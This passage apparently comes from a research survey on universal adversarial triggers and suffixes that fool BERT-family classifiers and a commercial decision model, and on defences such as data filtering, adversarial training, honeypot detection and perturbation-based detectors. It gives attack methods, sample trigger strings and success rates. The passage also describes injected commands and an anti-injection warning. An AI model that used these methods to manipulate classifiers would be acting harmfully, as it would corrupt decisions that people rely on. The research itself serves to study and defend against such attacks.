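Here x + δ is the text with δ added to each of its embeddings, y is the correct label, and ε is the maximum length of δ, set well below the length of a typical embedding. The search changes δ in small steps that raise the loss, and shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

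The table gives the results for three of the datasets at the highest limit. In CoLA, the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The CoLA score is a correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other two scores are accuracies.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Random vector | Optimised vector | A separate optimised vector for each word |
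|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.585 | 0.608 |
| QNLI | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.499 | 0.908 |
| CoLA | 0.585 | 0.578 | 0.168 | 0.346 |

A random vector of the maximum allowed length had almost no effect, so the damage depends on the vector's direction. With the adversarial vector, BERT did no better on QNLI than a model that gives every text the same answer. The adversarial vector may therefore act like a trigger for one label, but Gao and Oates don't report which labels BERT chose.

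Using a separate vector for each word did less damage than using a single vector for all words, even though an attacker could match the single vector's damage by setting every separate vector equal to it. The search probably had too few examples of rare words to find good vectors for them.

Shifting a token's embedding also left 84% to 88% of its five nearest neighbours unchanged on average, so the vector did not work by turning one word into another, such as "good" into "bad".

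This is evidence of a weakness in how BERT uses its embedding space, but it doesn't rule out artefacts. If fine-tuning on SST-2 taught BERT to associate many words with "negative", δ could be a small step in the direction those words share. Adding δ to each word of a 19-word review would then push the classification slightly towards "negative" 19 times. Comparing δ with the embeddings of high-PMI words would test this, but Gao and Oates leave the explanation to future work.

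They also tried to turn the perturbation back into text by replacing one token with the word nearest to its shifted embedding. In one example, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and BERT correctly changed its label from "grammatical" to "ungrammatical". They list a few examples but give no success rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks that use real words.

### Triggers that disturb a hidden layer

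Trying a trigger on a classifier trained for another task is a better test of whether it depends on the original task's dataset. *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models* (Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues, 2023) did this with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

Their search ignores the labels. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of vectors into the next. If l is the output of one layer and t is the current trigger, the attacker looks for a new trigger t′ that changes that output as much as possible:

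maximise over t′: the average size of l(t′ ⊕ x) − l(t ⊕ x) over many texts x.

The attacker expects a large disturbance in the middle of the network to carry through to the prediction. As in HotFlip, the attacker uses a linear approximation to estimate the disturbance each candidate causes, then checks the best candidates by their fooling rate, the share of predictions that change.

For comparison, Tsymboi and colleagues ran a version of Wallace and colleagues' search that also needs no labels. The table gives average fooling rates in per cent, calculated from their results for triggers of up to three words on MRPC, QNLI and SST-2.

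| Where the trigger is tested | Wallace and colleagues' search | Layerwise search |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same task | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| Different model, same task | 30.5 | 39.8 |
| Same model, different task | 16.4 | 23.5 |

The layerwise search improved transfer between models by 9.3 percentage points and transfer between tasks by 7.1. The gain between models averaged 18 points on MRPC but less than 3 on SST-2. The gain between tasks averaged 14 points for ALBERT but only 3 for RoBERTa.

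The comparison also gives the layerwise method an advantage. To test transfer, Tsymboi and colleagues took the best layerwise trigger for each layer, tried them all on the target model, and kept the one that worked best. They tried only one trigger from the other method. They acknowledge that this selection is crucial, so the gains may come more from choosing among several triggers than from attacking hidden layers.

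In the table, layerwise triggers lost about a quarter of their effect on a different model and more than half on a different task. Much of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from what the model learned for the task. The remaining 23.5% is harder to attribute to one dataset. Some of it may be an ordinary reaction to stray words, especially on MRPC, and the comparison includes no random triggers to test for this.

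Transfer to film reviews was poor except on ALBERT. Triggers from the other two tasks changed only 5% to 9% of BERT's and RoBERTa's predictions on SST-2. The trigger "unsuitable improper whether" changed over a third of BERT's and RoBERTa's predictions on SST-2, but "unsuitable" and "improper" are real criticism in a film review. It also changed 23% of ALBERT's predictions on MRPC, where those words have no bearing on the answer, so only the MRPC result suggests a weakness that the two tasks share.

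Tsymboi and colleagues point to both the task's dataset and pre-training as sources of the weakness. Many of their trigger words have high PMI with a label, and attacks on the higher layers usually worked best. Earlier research they cite found that fine-tuning mostly changes those layers, so this result is consistent with a weakness learned from the task's dataset. For triggers that transfer between tasks, they suggest that the cause may instead be a bias from pre-training.

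### Triggers from plain text

In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022), Xu, Chen and colleagues computed triggers on a pre-trained language model using only ordinary text and nothing from the classification task, then tested them on classifiers built from that model. (This is a different Xu from the one who led the attack on LEGAL-BERT.)

RoBERTa is pre-trained to fill in blanks, and a prompt-based classifier uses this training. For a film review, it adds "It was ___." and checks whether "good" or "bad" fits the blank better. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned such classifiers on 16 examples per label, or 64 for detecting fake reviews and fake news.

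One search for triggers used Wikipedia text with some words hidden and looked for a string that made RoBERTa least likely to predict them. It used no labels and no text from the tasks, and it returned strings such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send".

The table gives average success rates over six datasets for five-token triggers, calculated from their results. An attack counts as a success if any of three triggers changes a correct prediction, and the random words were also tried three times.

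| Classifier under attack | Random words | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, prompt-based | 17.7% | 49.9% |
| BERT, prompt-based, with RoBERTa's triggers | not reported | 41.3% |
| RoBERTa, conventionally fine-tuned | 7.0% | 9.3% |

The prompt-based result is hard to explain by artefacts in the task's data, because with 16 examples per label, words like "Replay" will hardly ever occur in the training set, let alone often enough to correlate with a label. The attack's success also depends heavily on how the developer words the prompt. On AG News, the success rate averaged 43.9% over four versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 38.3 points.

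The last row shows how strongly the weakness depends on the training method. A conventionally fine-tuned classifier discards the blank and learns a new output layer from scratch. Xu and colleagues searched separately for triggers against this design, but the ones they found barely beat random words. They attribute this to how much fine-tuning changes the vector the classifier uses to compute its answer. The prompt-based classifiers also became harder to attack when trained on more examples.

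Xu and colleagues attribute the triggers to RoBERTa's pre-training text. Some of it came from web pages, and careless cleaning left in button labels and bits of code. RoBERTa could have learned false associations from them. This explanation resembles the one based on dataset artefacts, except that the artefacts are in the pre-training corpus instead of the task's dataset.

Xu and colleagues inferred the cause from the triggers' resemblance to remnants of web pages and did not count the strings in the corpus. The transfer to BERT is also hard to explain this way, because BERT trained on books and the text of Wikipedia articles, where "Email Cancel Send" should be rare. BERT may have answered wrongly just because the text was odd. Testing it with random words would have shown how much of the 41.3% to attribute to that.

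### Models with no training set for the task

A language model can also act as a zero-shot classifier, without labelled examples. The developer describes the task in a prompt and compares the probabilities of the possible label words. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) looked for universal triggers to attack models used this way. These triggers are called suffixes because they go at the end of the input. Gumbel–Softmax replaces the choice of a single token with a weighted mixture of tokens, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights.

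In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) report that universal adversarial suffixes lowered the accuracy of open language models on several tasks. This suggests that a model can have such a weakness without being trained on a dataset for the task. But the models' pre-training data may have included public benchmarks, and even their labels.

Liu and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial typed decision model. It takes a document and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. Developers use the same model for every task and change only the question.

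They used nine collections of documents, including news items, patents and court decisions, and chose one yes-or-no question for each collection, such as whether a news item is about sports. They attacked only documents for which the correct answer was "yes" and Jev had given that answer a probability of at least 80%. For each collection, they used ten documents to search for one suffix, relying only on the probabilities Jev returned, and then tested the suffix on other documents.

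The suffixes changed the answer to "no" on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none. The suffixes' success rate varied by collection, from 10% on AG News to 67% on patents.

These are clearer errors than many of those on SST or SNLI. No suffix could contain a word related to its question, so a suffix for sports news could not mention a team or a league. Liu and colleagues also left film reviews out of the total, because added words can change a review's sentiment. They counted only answers that were correct and confident before the suffix was added, so Jev's ordinary mistakes can't inflate the rate. But they tested only changes from "yes" to "no", and the opposite change may be easier or harder.

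The suffixes also worked on other tasks, but very unevenly. Liu and colleagues tried each suffix on 20 documents from each of the eight other collections, and the average success rate was 18%. One suffix, computed on full scientific papers with a question about computer science, succeeded on 90% to 100% of documents in five other collections. It raises the overall average so much that the other eight suffixes can have averaged at most about 13%.

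The same suffix worked on only 50% of unseen papers from its own collection, perhaps because those papers are much longer. It succeeded on at least 90% of AG News items. The suffix computed on AG News succeeded on only 10% of them, so that low rate reflects a poor search rather than a robust model.

Liu and colleagues assembled one of the five collections themselves from the newest abstracts on a public archive of scientific papers. There was no existing dataset whose artefacts Jev could have learned, so this collection is close to a clean test of whether the attack depends on such artefacts. The suffix from the full papers still changed the answer on at least 18 of 20 abstracts.

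Jev may have trained on some of the older benchmarks, and TypeSafe, the company behind it, has not opened the model to inspection. A little indirect evidence suggests that Jev has not learned the quirks of every dataset. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) substitutes typed decision models for the trained classifiers in 24 published papers. Jev fell short of the original method on 34 test sets, and the study lists unstated labelling conventions among the causes. Accuracy recovers when the question states the convention, which is one sign of this cause. A model that had learned a dataset thoroughly should not need to be told its conventions, although Jev could still have picked up a few telltale words.

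### Whether the suffixes work as statements

Because Jev is a general model, it may take a suffix as an instruction or as a claim about the right answer.

In 10,240 paired tests on emails, plain commands to answer "no", forged copies of Jev's own output and similar tricks never changed a correct answer. A fluent note claiming that someone had already checked the message and found the answer to be "no" barely changed the probabilities. The nine successful suffixes are much less coherent. Most contain a word for the negative answer, and five contain a garbled question about whether that answer is accurate.

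Liu and colleagues conclude that the suffixes work as surface patterns, meaning that particular words in a particular order push the answer towards "no", whatever the words mean. Their first test compared the original suffixes with altered versions. The originals changed 46% of answers when retested. Shuffling the words or deleting the negative word reduced this to zero, and replacing the negative word with its opposite reduced it to 3%.

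But these changes would also destroy a meaningful statement. "The answer is no" stops supporting "no" if someone shuffles its words, deletes "no" or replaces it with "yes". A better test would change the words but keep the meaning. The most useful alteration was deleting the word "question", which expresses no request or claim. Deleting it still reduced the success rate to 4%.

Two other tests separate the explanations better. In one, the developer's question warned Jev to treat any instructions in the document only as content and not to follow them. In the other, Jev chose between named options instead of judging whether a statement was true. If Jev were obeying the suffix, the warning should help, and the form of the question should matter little. The table gives the percentage of answers changed.

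| Collection | Yes-or-no question | With the warning | Choice of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia entries | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Patents | 73 | 100 | 0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Court decisions | 63 | 97 | 0 |
| Full scientific papers | 50 | 97 | 0 |
| Short questions (TREC) | 60 | 17 | 37 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 33 | 0 | 27 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 46 | 4 | 46 |
| AG News | 10 | 3 | 13 |

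In the first five rows, the suffixes contain the garbled question, and the results strongly favour a surface pattern. The warning made the attack more successful, which Liu and colleagues trace to words it shares with the suffixes, including "question". When they deleted that word from the DBpedia suffix, the suffix stopped working on the plain question but still changed all 30 answers when the warning was present, apparently because the warning supplied the missing word.

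The results look different in the last four rows, where the warning cut the number of changed answers from 42 to 7 and the suffixes usually worked on both forms of the question. This is roughly what one would expect if the suffix's meaning influenced Jev's answers. Liu and colleagues limit their strongest claims to the first five collections, but their overall conclusion that the suffixes do not act as instructions is too broad, given the results for the other four.

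### Corpus, embeddings or meaning

No single alternative to task artefacts explains all these attacks. Xu and colleagues' triggers are the main evidence that the pre-training corpus is responsible, because the search for them used only the language model and plain text. Transfer between tasks is also consistent with this explanation, though Tsymboi and colleagues' results lack a control. Nobody has shown that a string occurs in the corpus in a way that would explain its effect, or that a model trained without such text resists the string.

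The best evidence for a weakness in embedding space comes from Gao and Oates. Triggers also transfer between models that share static embeddings on Yelp, which adds some support. But the embeddings can't fully explain these attacks. Xu and colleagues' two kinds of classifier started from the same RoBERTa embeddings, yet only the prompt-based kind was easy to attack with triggers computed on the pre-trained model. Shuffling the words of a suffix for Jev removed its effect, even though the words themselves were the same. In both cases, the later stages of the model must matter too.

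The meaning of the added words is a plausible explanation only for some of the suffixes that work on Jev and other general models. It can't explain Gao and Oates's vector, which has no meaning, and it explains "Videos Loading Replay" poorly. Even for Jev, clear statements fail, which counts against it. The five garbled questions suggest a mixture of causes. Liu and colleagues propose that Jev treats the added question as evidence about the real one. On this account, the words matter because they look like part of the developer's question, not because Jev treats their content as true.

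Conventional fine-tuning removed most of the weakness that Xu and colleagues found in RoBERTa, but fine-tuned models are still vulnerable to triggers computed directly on them. As a model is trained more on a task, new weaknesses learned from the task's dataset may therefore replace those inherited from pre-training.

### Whether "artefact" still explains anything

One could save the artefact explanation by extending it to all of a model's training text. Xu and colleagues come close to this when they blame uncleaned web pages. Extending the explanation this far risks making it impossible to refute. Nearly everything a language model does reflects some pattern in its training text, so saying that a trigger exploits an artefact of the corpus could mean only that it exploits something the model learned.

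The term "artefact" was more informative for SNLI. Word counts alone predicted that "tv" would work as a trigger, and the pattern was an accident of crowd workers' habits rather than a requirement of the task.

Artefacts are harder to define in pre-training data, because whether a pattern counts as one depends on how the model is later used. RoBERTa was trained to predict missing words, so if its training text contained button labels, learning which words appear near them was part of doing the task well. The association becomes an accident only when a developer reuses the model to classify film reviews. The same association could help a program that removes button labels from web pages.

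The extended explanation can still be worth testing if it names a specific flaw in how the text was collected and makes a prediction that could prove false. "RoBERTa learned from uncleaned web pages" meets the first condition. To meet the second, researchers could choose common button labels by their frequency in the corpus, without consulting the model, and test whether they work better as triggers than equally frequent words. They could also train two small language models on the same text, one with the button labels and one without. Outsiders can't run either test for Jev because they have no access to its training data. Calling its suffixes artefacts would therefore explain nothing at present, whereas the finding that the suffixes depend on words shared with the developer's question already predicts when a warning will fail.

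## Whether defences and cleaner data remove the vulnerability

If dataset artefacts make triggers work, as Wallace and colleagues proposed, removing the artefacts should make triggers fail. A defence that targets artefacts therefore also tests their explanation. An old trigger may stop working only because the model is now vulnerable to a different word, so the test requires a new trigger search on the repaired model. It also requires measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary texts, since a model that has learned less may react less to everything.

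If newly generated triggers failed on an otherwise accurate model trained on the repaired data, that would be good evidence for the artefact explanation. If they still worked, the result would be harder to interpret, because the repair might have missed some artefacts.

### Three ways to remove artefacts

The first way is to delete training examples that are too easy. AFLite, a filtering algorithm, does this in four steps.

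1. Turn each example into a vector with a pretrained model.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these vectors, each on a random part of the data, and test each one on the rest.
3. For each example, compute the share of these tests in which the classifiers labelled it correctly.
4. Delete the examples with the highest shares, and repeat until few easy ones remain.

If the classifiers got "Nobody is in a pool" right in 58 of 60 tests, AFLite would delete it, probably along with many other contradictions that contain "nobody". But it would also delete pairs that are easy for good reasons, such as a valid step from "dog" to "animal". In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) try a more targeted approach. They look for patterns in the hypotheses that reveal the label and use them to down-sample the data.

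The second way leaves the data alone and trains the model against a hypothesis-only classifier. This adversary tries to guess the label from the vector that the main model computes for the hypothesis. The main model learns to label pairs correctly while making the adversary fail:

minimise: L(main model) − λ × L(adversary),

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) concludes only that techniques like this "may help" to reduce the bias. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) reports better results with several adversaries at once. Models trained this way did better on SNLI's hard examples than models trained against one adversary, and they generalised better to 12 inference datasets. A linear classifier could no longer recover the bias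 from the vectors, but a non-linear one still might, so the guarantee covers only models that make their final decision with a linear classifier.

The third way is to add counterfactually edited examples. An editor changes the premise just enough to change the correct label and leaves the hypothesis unchanged. "A boy in a large pool" contradicts "Nobody is in a pool", but "An empty pool" entails it. If editors wrote one premise per label for every hypothesis containing "nobody", the word would be equally common in all three classes and its PMI would be zero. People can write these edits, or a language model can, as in Jaimes's work on SNLI.

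A short search found no experiment that runs a trigger search on a model before and after any of these three treatments. That would be the most direct test of the artefact explanation, so the evidence below is less direct.

### Finding shortcuts and editing them out

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, connects artefacts in the data to a model's behaviour and then tries to repair the model. A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. It proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI, and 172 remained after Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty and duplicate ones. They then kept the ten highest-scoring patterns among those that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

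They then checked whether the classifier predicted the wrong label in examples where a pattern pointed to it. Patterns that passed this check went on to the rewriting test with GPT-4o. After each rewrite, the pattern's own program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label had not changed. A pattern counted as used only if the classifier's probability for the associated label fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

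Removing word overlap had the largest effect on MultiNLI, lowering the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the program defined overlap. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points. This is much smaller than the effect of adding "nobody" to SNLI hypotheses, perhaps because a real contradiction contains other evidence for its label.

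All ten patterns from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, passed the test on both BERT and RoBERTa. Some are clearly artefacts. On BERT, removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered the probability of "toxic" by 52 points, though mentioning a group is not an insult. But the largest effect, 67 points, came from removing words like "idiot" and "stupid". A good classifier should react to those, so UNMASK can show that a model uses a pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious.

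Ravuru and Srivastava had most success repairing the MultiNLI models with a product of experts. They train the main model alongside a shallow one that receives only the patterns that passed the rewriting test, and multiply the two models' probabilities. The main model gains little from learning what the shallow model already predicts, which pushes it to learn something else. A weighted version raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test of misleading word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI itself fell by at most 1.2 points.

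These gains are little evidence of resistance to triggers, because a fixed trigger can't create word overlap. A better test would be to attack BERT with "nobody" and with newly computed trigger words before and after the repair, but Ravuru and Srivastava report no such attack.

Their result on film reviews fits the artefact explanation less well. They found no pattern on SST-2 that BERT used as a shortcut, yet triggers work very well on SST classifiers, including some relatives of BERT. One possible reason is that UNMASK misses rare words. It searches a sample of 5,000 examples for patterns, so it would almost certainly miss a director's surname like "Hickenlooper", whereas a gradient search scores every word in the vocabulary.

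### Retraining on the triggers themselves

In adversarial training, the defender finds triggers, attaches them to training examples, keeps the correct labels and retrains the model. This can be done without identifying what causes the weakness.

Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA for one more epoch (one pass through the training data) on SNLI examples with triggers attached. They tested the model on the same challenge set before and after, so their experiment can show whether ELECTRA learned to resist known attacks, but not whether a new search would find triggers that still fool it.

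In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (May 2026), Arockiaraj and colleagues repeated the cycle 100 times on SST. After each round, they searched for new triggers that made the current model label negative reviews as positive, and added them to the data for the next round. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | No trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 82.5 | 3.0 |
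| Original reviews, plus copies with triggers on 60% | 78.7 | 32.9 |
| Original reviews, plus copies with triggers on all | 78.0 | 32.9 |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9 | 48.8 |

(The abstract gives the starting point as 12%, which matches the score of their more fluent triggers in a different experiment.)

Since the search starts again after each round, the last column appears to measure resistance to fresh triggers, which is a much better test than a fixed list of old ones. The retrained models resist somewhat, but even the best still mislabels more than half of the negative reviews. Progress was slow and uneven, with accuracy under attack between 11% and 23% after 20 rounds, depending on the settings. Arockiaraj and colleagues don't report whether the earliest triggers still work on the final model, or how well it resists longer triggers or a different search.

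A more serious problem is that both columns seem to cover only negative reviews, because the test subsets, according to the paper, contain only examples of the label that the attacker wants to change. A model that answered "negative" more often would improve in both columns, and its mistakes on positive reviews would not appear. This is a real risk because the triggers are phrases like "vividly thought-provoking captivating", and a model that learns to ignore such praise at the start of a review may also ignore it when a critic means it.

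Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude that the original weakness came from the dataset rather than the model, because training on the altered reviews alone worked best. This doesn't follow, because new training data changes a model's weights whatever the source of the weakness. The same improvement could occur if the fault lay in the model's embeddings or design.

### Planting a weakness to catch the attacker

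DARCY, a defence by Le and colleagues, leaves the classifier's natural weaknesses in place and plants words that create stronger ones, as bait for the attacker's search. To protect the label "positive", for example, the defender might make the classifier treat "queen gambit" as a cue for that label. A second network takes the output of the classifier's last layer and flags texts that produce the same response as the bait.

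How well this works depends on what the attacker knows. The table gives the share of attacks that DARCY detected. The first two rows cover recurrent networks, CNNs and BERT on four datasets, with five planted words per label.

| Attacker | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the ordinary search, unaware of the bait | 95–100% | 0.1–11% |
| Also unaware, but skips the 20 best candidates at each step | 72–100% | 0.1–15% |
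| Knows about the bait and trains a copy of the detector | Almost none with one planted word, about 90% with more than five | Not listed |
| Has the detector itself | Far fewer, however many words the defender plants | Not listed |

One planted word per label is too few, as the second row shows. Detection on SST with BERT fell from 84% to 1.6% when the attacker skipped the top candidates. With five words, it stayed at 89%, and the false-alarm rate was 1.6%.

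Even a 1.6% false-positive rate can be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 reviews contain a trigger. DARCY would catch 89 of them but also flag about 1,600 reviews without one, so roughly 19 in 20 alarms would be false. A website could perhaps have people check the flagged reviews, but it couldn't safely delete them all.

DARCY is also vulnerable to a later attack, which Peng and colleagues report cuts its detection rate by at least 40.8% on recurrent networks and 90.6% on CNNs.

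DARCY shows that a word correlated with a label in the training data can attract the search for triggers when the correlation is strong enough. It can't confirm that natural triggers consist of artefacts, because it doesn't remove any artefacts. A simpler defence in the same experiments gives some evidence of how many natural weaknesses there are. The defender attacks the model several times and trains a detector on the triggers found. This caught only 37% to 68% of ordinary attacks on SST, compared with at least 87% on the other three datasets. Le and colleagues attribute the lower rate on SST to its many artefacts.

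### Using a universal perturbation as a detector

*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* turns the attack into a test of incoming texts. The defender computes one vector δ that changes most of BERT's predictions when added to the embeddings, then runs the model twice on each text x, once normally and once with a weakened δ. If

f(x) ≠ f(x + 0.5δ),

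the detector flags the text. The idea is that an attacker who makes small changes leaves a text only just across the boundary between two labels, so a slight push moves it back. An ordinary text should be further from the boundary.

"Data-free" here means the defender needs neither training data for the task nor examples of attacks. To compute δ, the researchers started from the embeddings of unrelated MultiNLI texts and adjusted them until BERT was at least 85% confident in a label. The second run adds almost no time because the model can process both versions in parallel.

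On SST-2, AG News and a larger set of film reviews called IMDB, the detector correctly labelled 81% to 96% of texts as altered or unaltered when every attack had succeeded, and 78% to 92% when the test also included failed attacks. The paper gives no false-alarm rates. If half of the texts were unaltered, an accuracy of 84% would mean that the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks averaged 16%.

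All the attacks were input-specific, and the attackers took no steps to avoid the detector. The detector may work less well on triggers, because a trigger search keeps lowering the loss and can push texts far past the decision boundary, whereas an attack that swaps synonyms can stop as soon as the label changes. In addition, the vector δ drives most predictions towards one label, so it may not change the prediction if the trigger has already produced that label.

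### Why odd wording is a weak signal

According to Song and colleagues, the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur 14 times each in SST on average, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. Such rare words could make an attack easy to catch, but general checks for odd text did badly in Le and colleagues' experiments. A tool that looks for misspellings was barely better than chance. Another, which measures how much a text's meaning changes when its first few words are removed, caught 61% to 87% of ordinary attacks but also flagged 30% to 59% of unaltered texts.

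Odd words are even harder to notice in a long text. Le and colleagues added a three-word trigger to the end of news articles and cut a fake-news detector's accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. When 78 people rated the articles' readability from 1 to 10, the trigger lowered the average rating only from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles.

An attacker can also avoid odd wording. Song and colleagues used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a phrase. Instead of swapping words, they move the noise vector n in the direction that raises the classifier's loss:

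n ← Π[n + η∇L],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to n, η is the step size, and Π pulls the result back if it strays too far from the starting point. Without that limit, the generator would start to produce gibberish. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose a trigger that balanced low accuracy against a low GPT-2 loss, a measure of how predictable the wording is.

The table compares their three-word triggers with those from Wallace and colleagues' search. The last column shows the best of 256 phrases from the same generator without gradient search. All figures are the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

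| Correct label | No trigger | Fluent trigger | Wallace and colleagues' search | Best random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.0 | but neither the: 43.0 | drown soggy timeout: 18.9 | 54.5 |
| SST, negative | 82.6 | combined energy efficiency: 20.0 | vividly riveting soar: 9.1 | 66.8 |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8 | he was jailed: 0.1 | alien spacecraft naked: 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5 | there is no: 2.5 | spaceship cats zombies: 0.1 | 11.6 |
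| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8 | he could leave: 54.6 | humans possesses energies: 47.2 | 58.0 |

Song and colleagues call their attacks slightly less successful. That is fair for SNLI, but on SST the fluent triggers left accuracy more than twice as high. Longer phrases narrowed the gap in some cases. For example, the eight-word trigger "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 8.6%.

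By most automatic measures, the fluent triggers were closer to ordinary text. Their words were more common, and on SNLI their GPT-2 loss was lower than that of the real sentences. The grammar results are less convincing. One checker found errors in 12.5% of the words in the SST triggers, compared with 15.6% in those from the older search. Those percentages match four and five errors in 32 words, so the difference may be a single mistake.

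When people were shown a fluent trigger and an older one, they chose the fluent one as more natural 78% of the time and the older one 11% of the time. When they judged whole texts one at a time, they called 44% of texts with fluent triggers natural, 23% of those with older triggers and 83% of unaltered texts. Most of the fluent attacks therefore did not pass as natural. But readers also called 14% of the unaltered texts unnatural, so a filter as strict as they were would reject many real reviews.

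Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, use BERT to generate triggers. They start with blanks, fill one position at a time with BERT, and keep words that help the attack. On SST-2, their triggers changed 80% of correct predictions on positive reviews and 74% on negative ones, compared with 89% and 84% for Wallace and colleagues' search. People preferred their wording in 79% of comparisons, although triggers such as "speedy empty constraints both on aimlessly" still read unnaturally.

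### Whether a fluent trigger keeps the true label

A more natural trigger is also more likely to be meaningful, and its meaning can change the text's correct label. Song and colleagues asked people whether the texts sounded natural, but not which label was correct.

On SNLI, the added text often changes the correct label. If the premise is about a man playing guitar, "A man is performing" follows from it, but "he was jailed a man is performing" does not, because the premise doesn't mention jail. "There is no a man is performing" reads like a denial. The model's new answer is reasonable in both cases, so the near-zero accuracy on entailed pairs is poor evidence of a fault. This would also explain why random fluent phrases did as well as optimised ones, since adding almost any new claim breaks an entailment.

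The SST triggers are better evidence. "Combined energy efficiency" expresses no opinion about a film, yet it made the classifier mislabel four in five negative reviews. Other triggers are less clear evidence. "A flat explosion empty over", used against positive reviews, contains "flat" and "empty", which critics use as complaints. One of Zhang and colleagues' IMDB triggers includes "absolutely amazing enjoyable", and Arockiaraj and colleagues' most effective fluent trigger is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Both phrases express plain opinions, and a classifier should give them some weight, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the rest of a review.

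A negation that leaves the correct label unchanged avoids the problem. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (2023) describes an attack on an ELECTRA model trained on SNLI. The attack adds "and false is not true", the phrase from the MultiNLI stress test, to every example. The model then recognised only 7% of entailed pairs but 93% of contradictions, as one would expect if it associates negation with contradiction. Because the phrase is always true, the changed answers are clearly errors.
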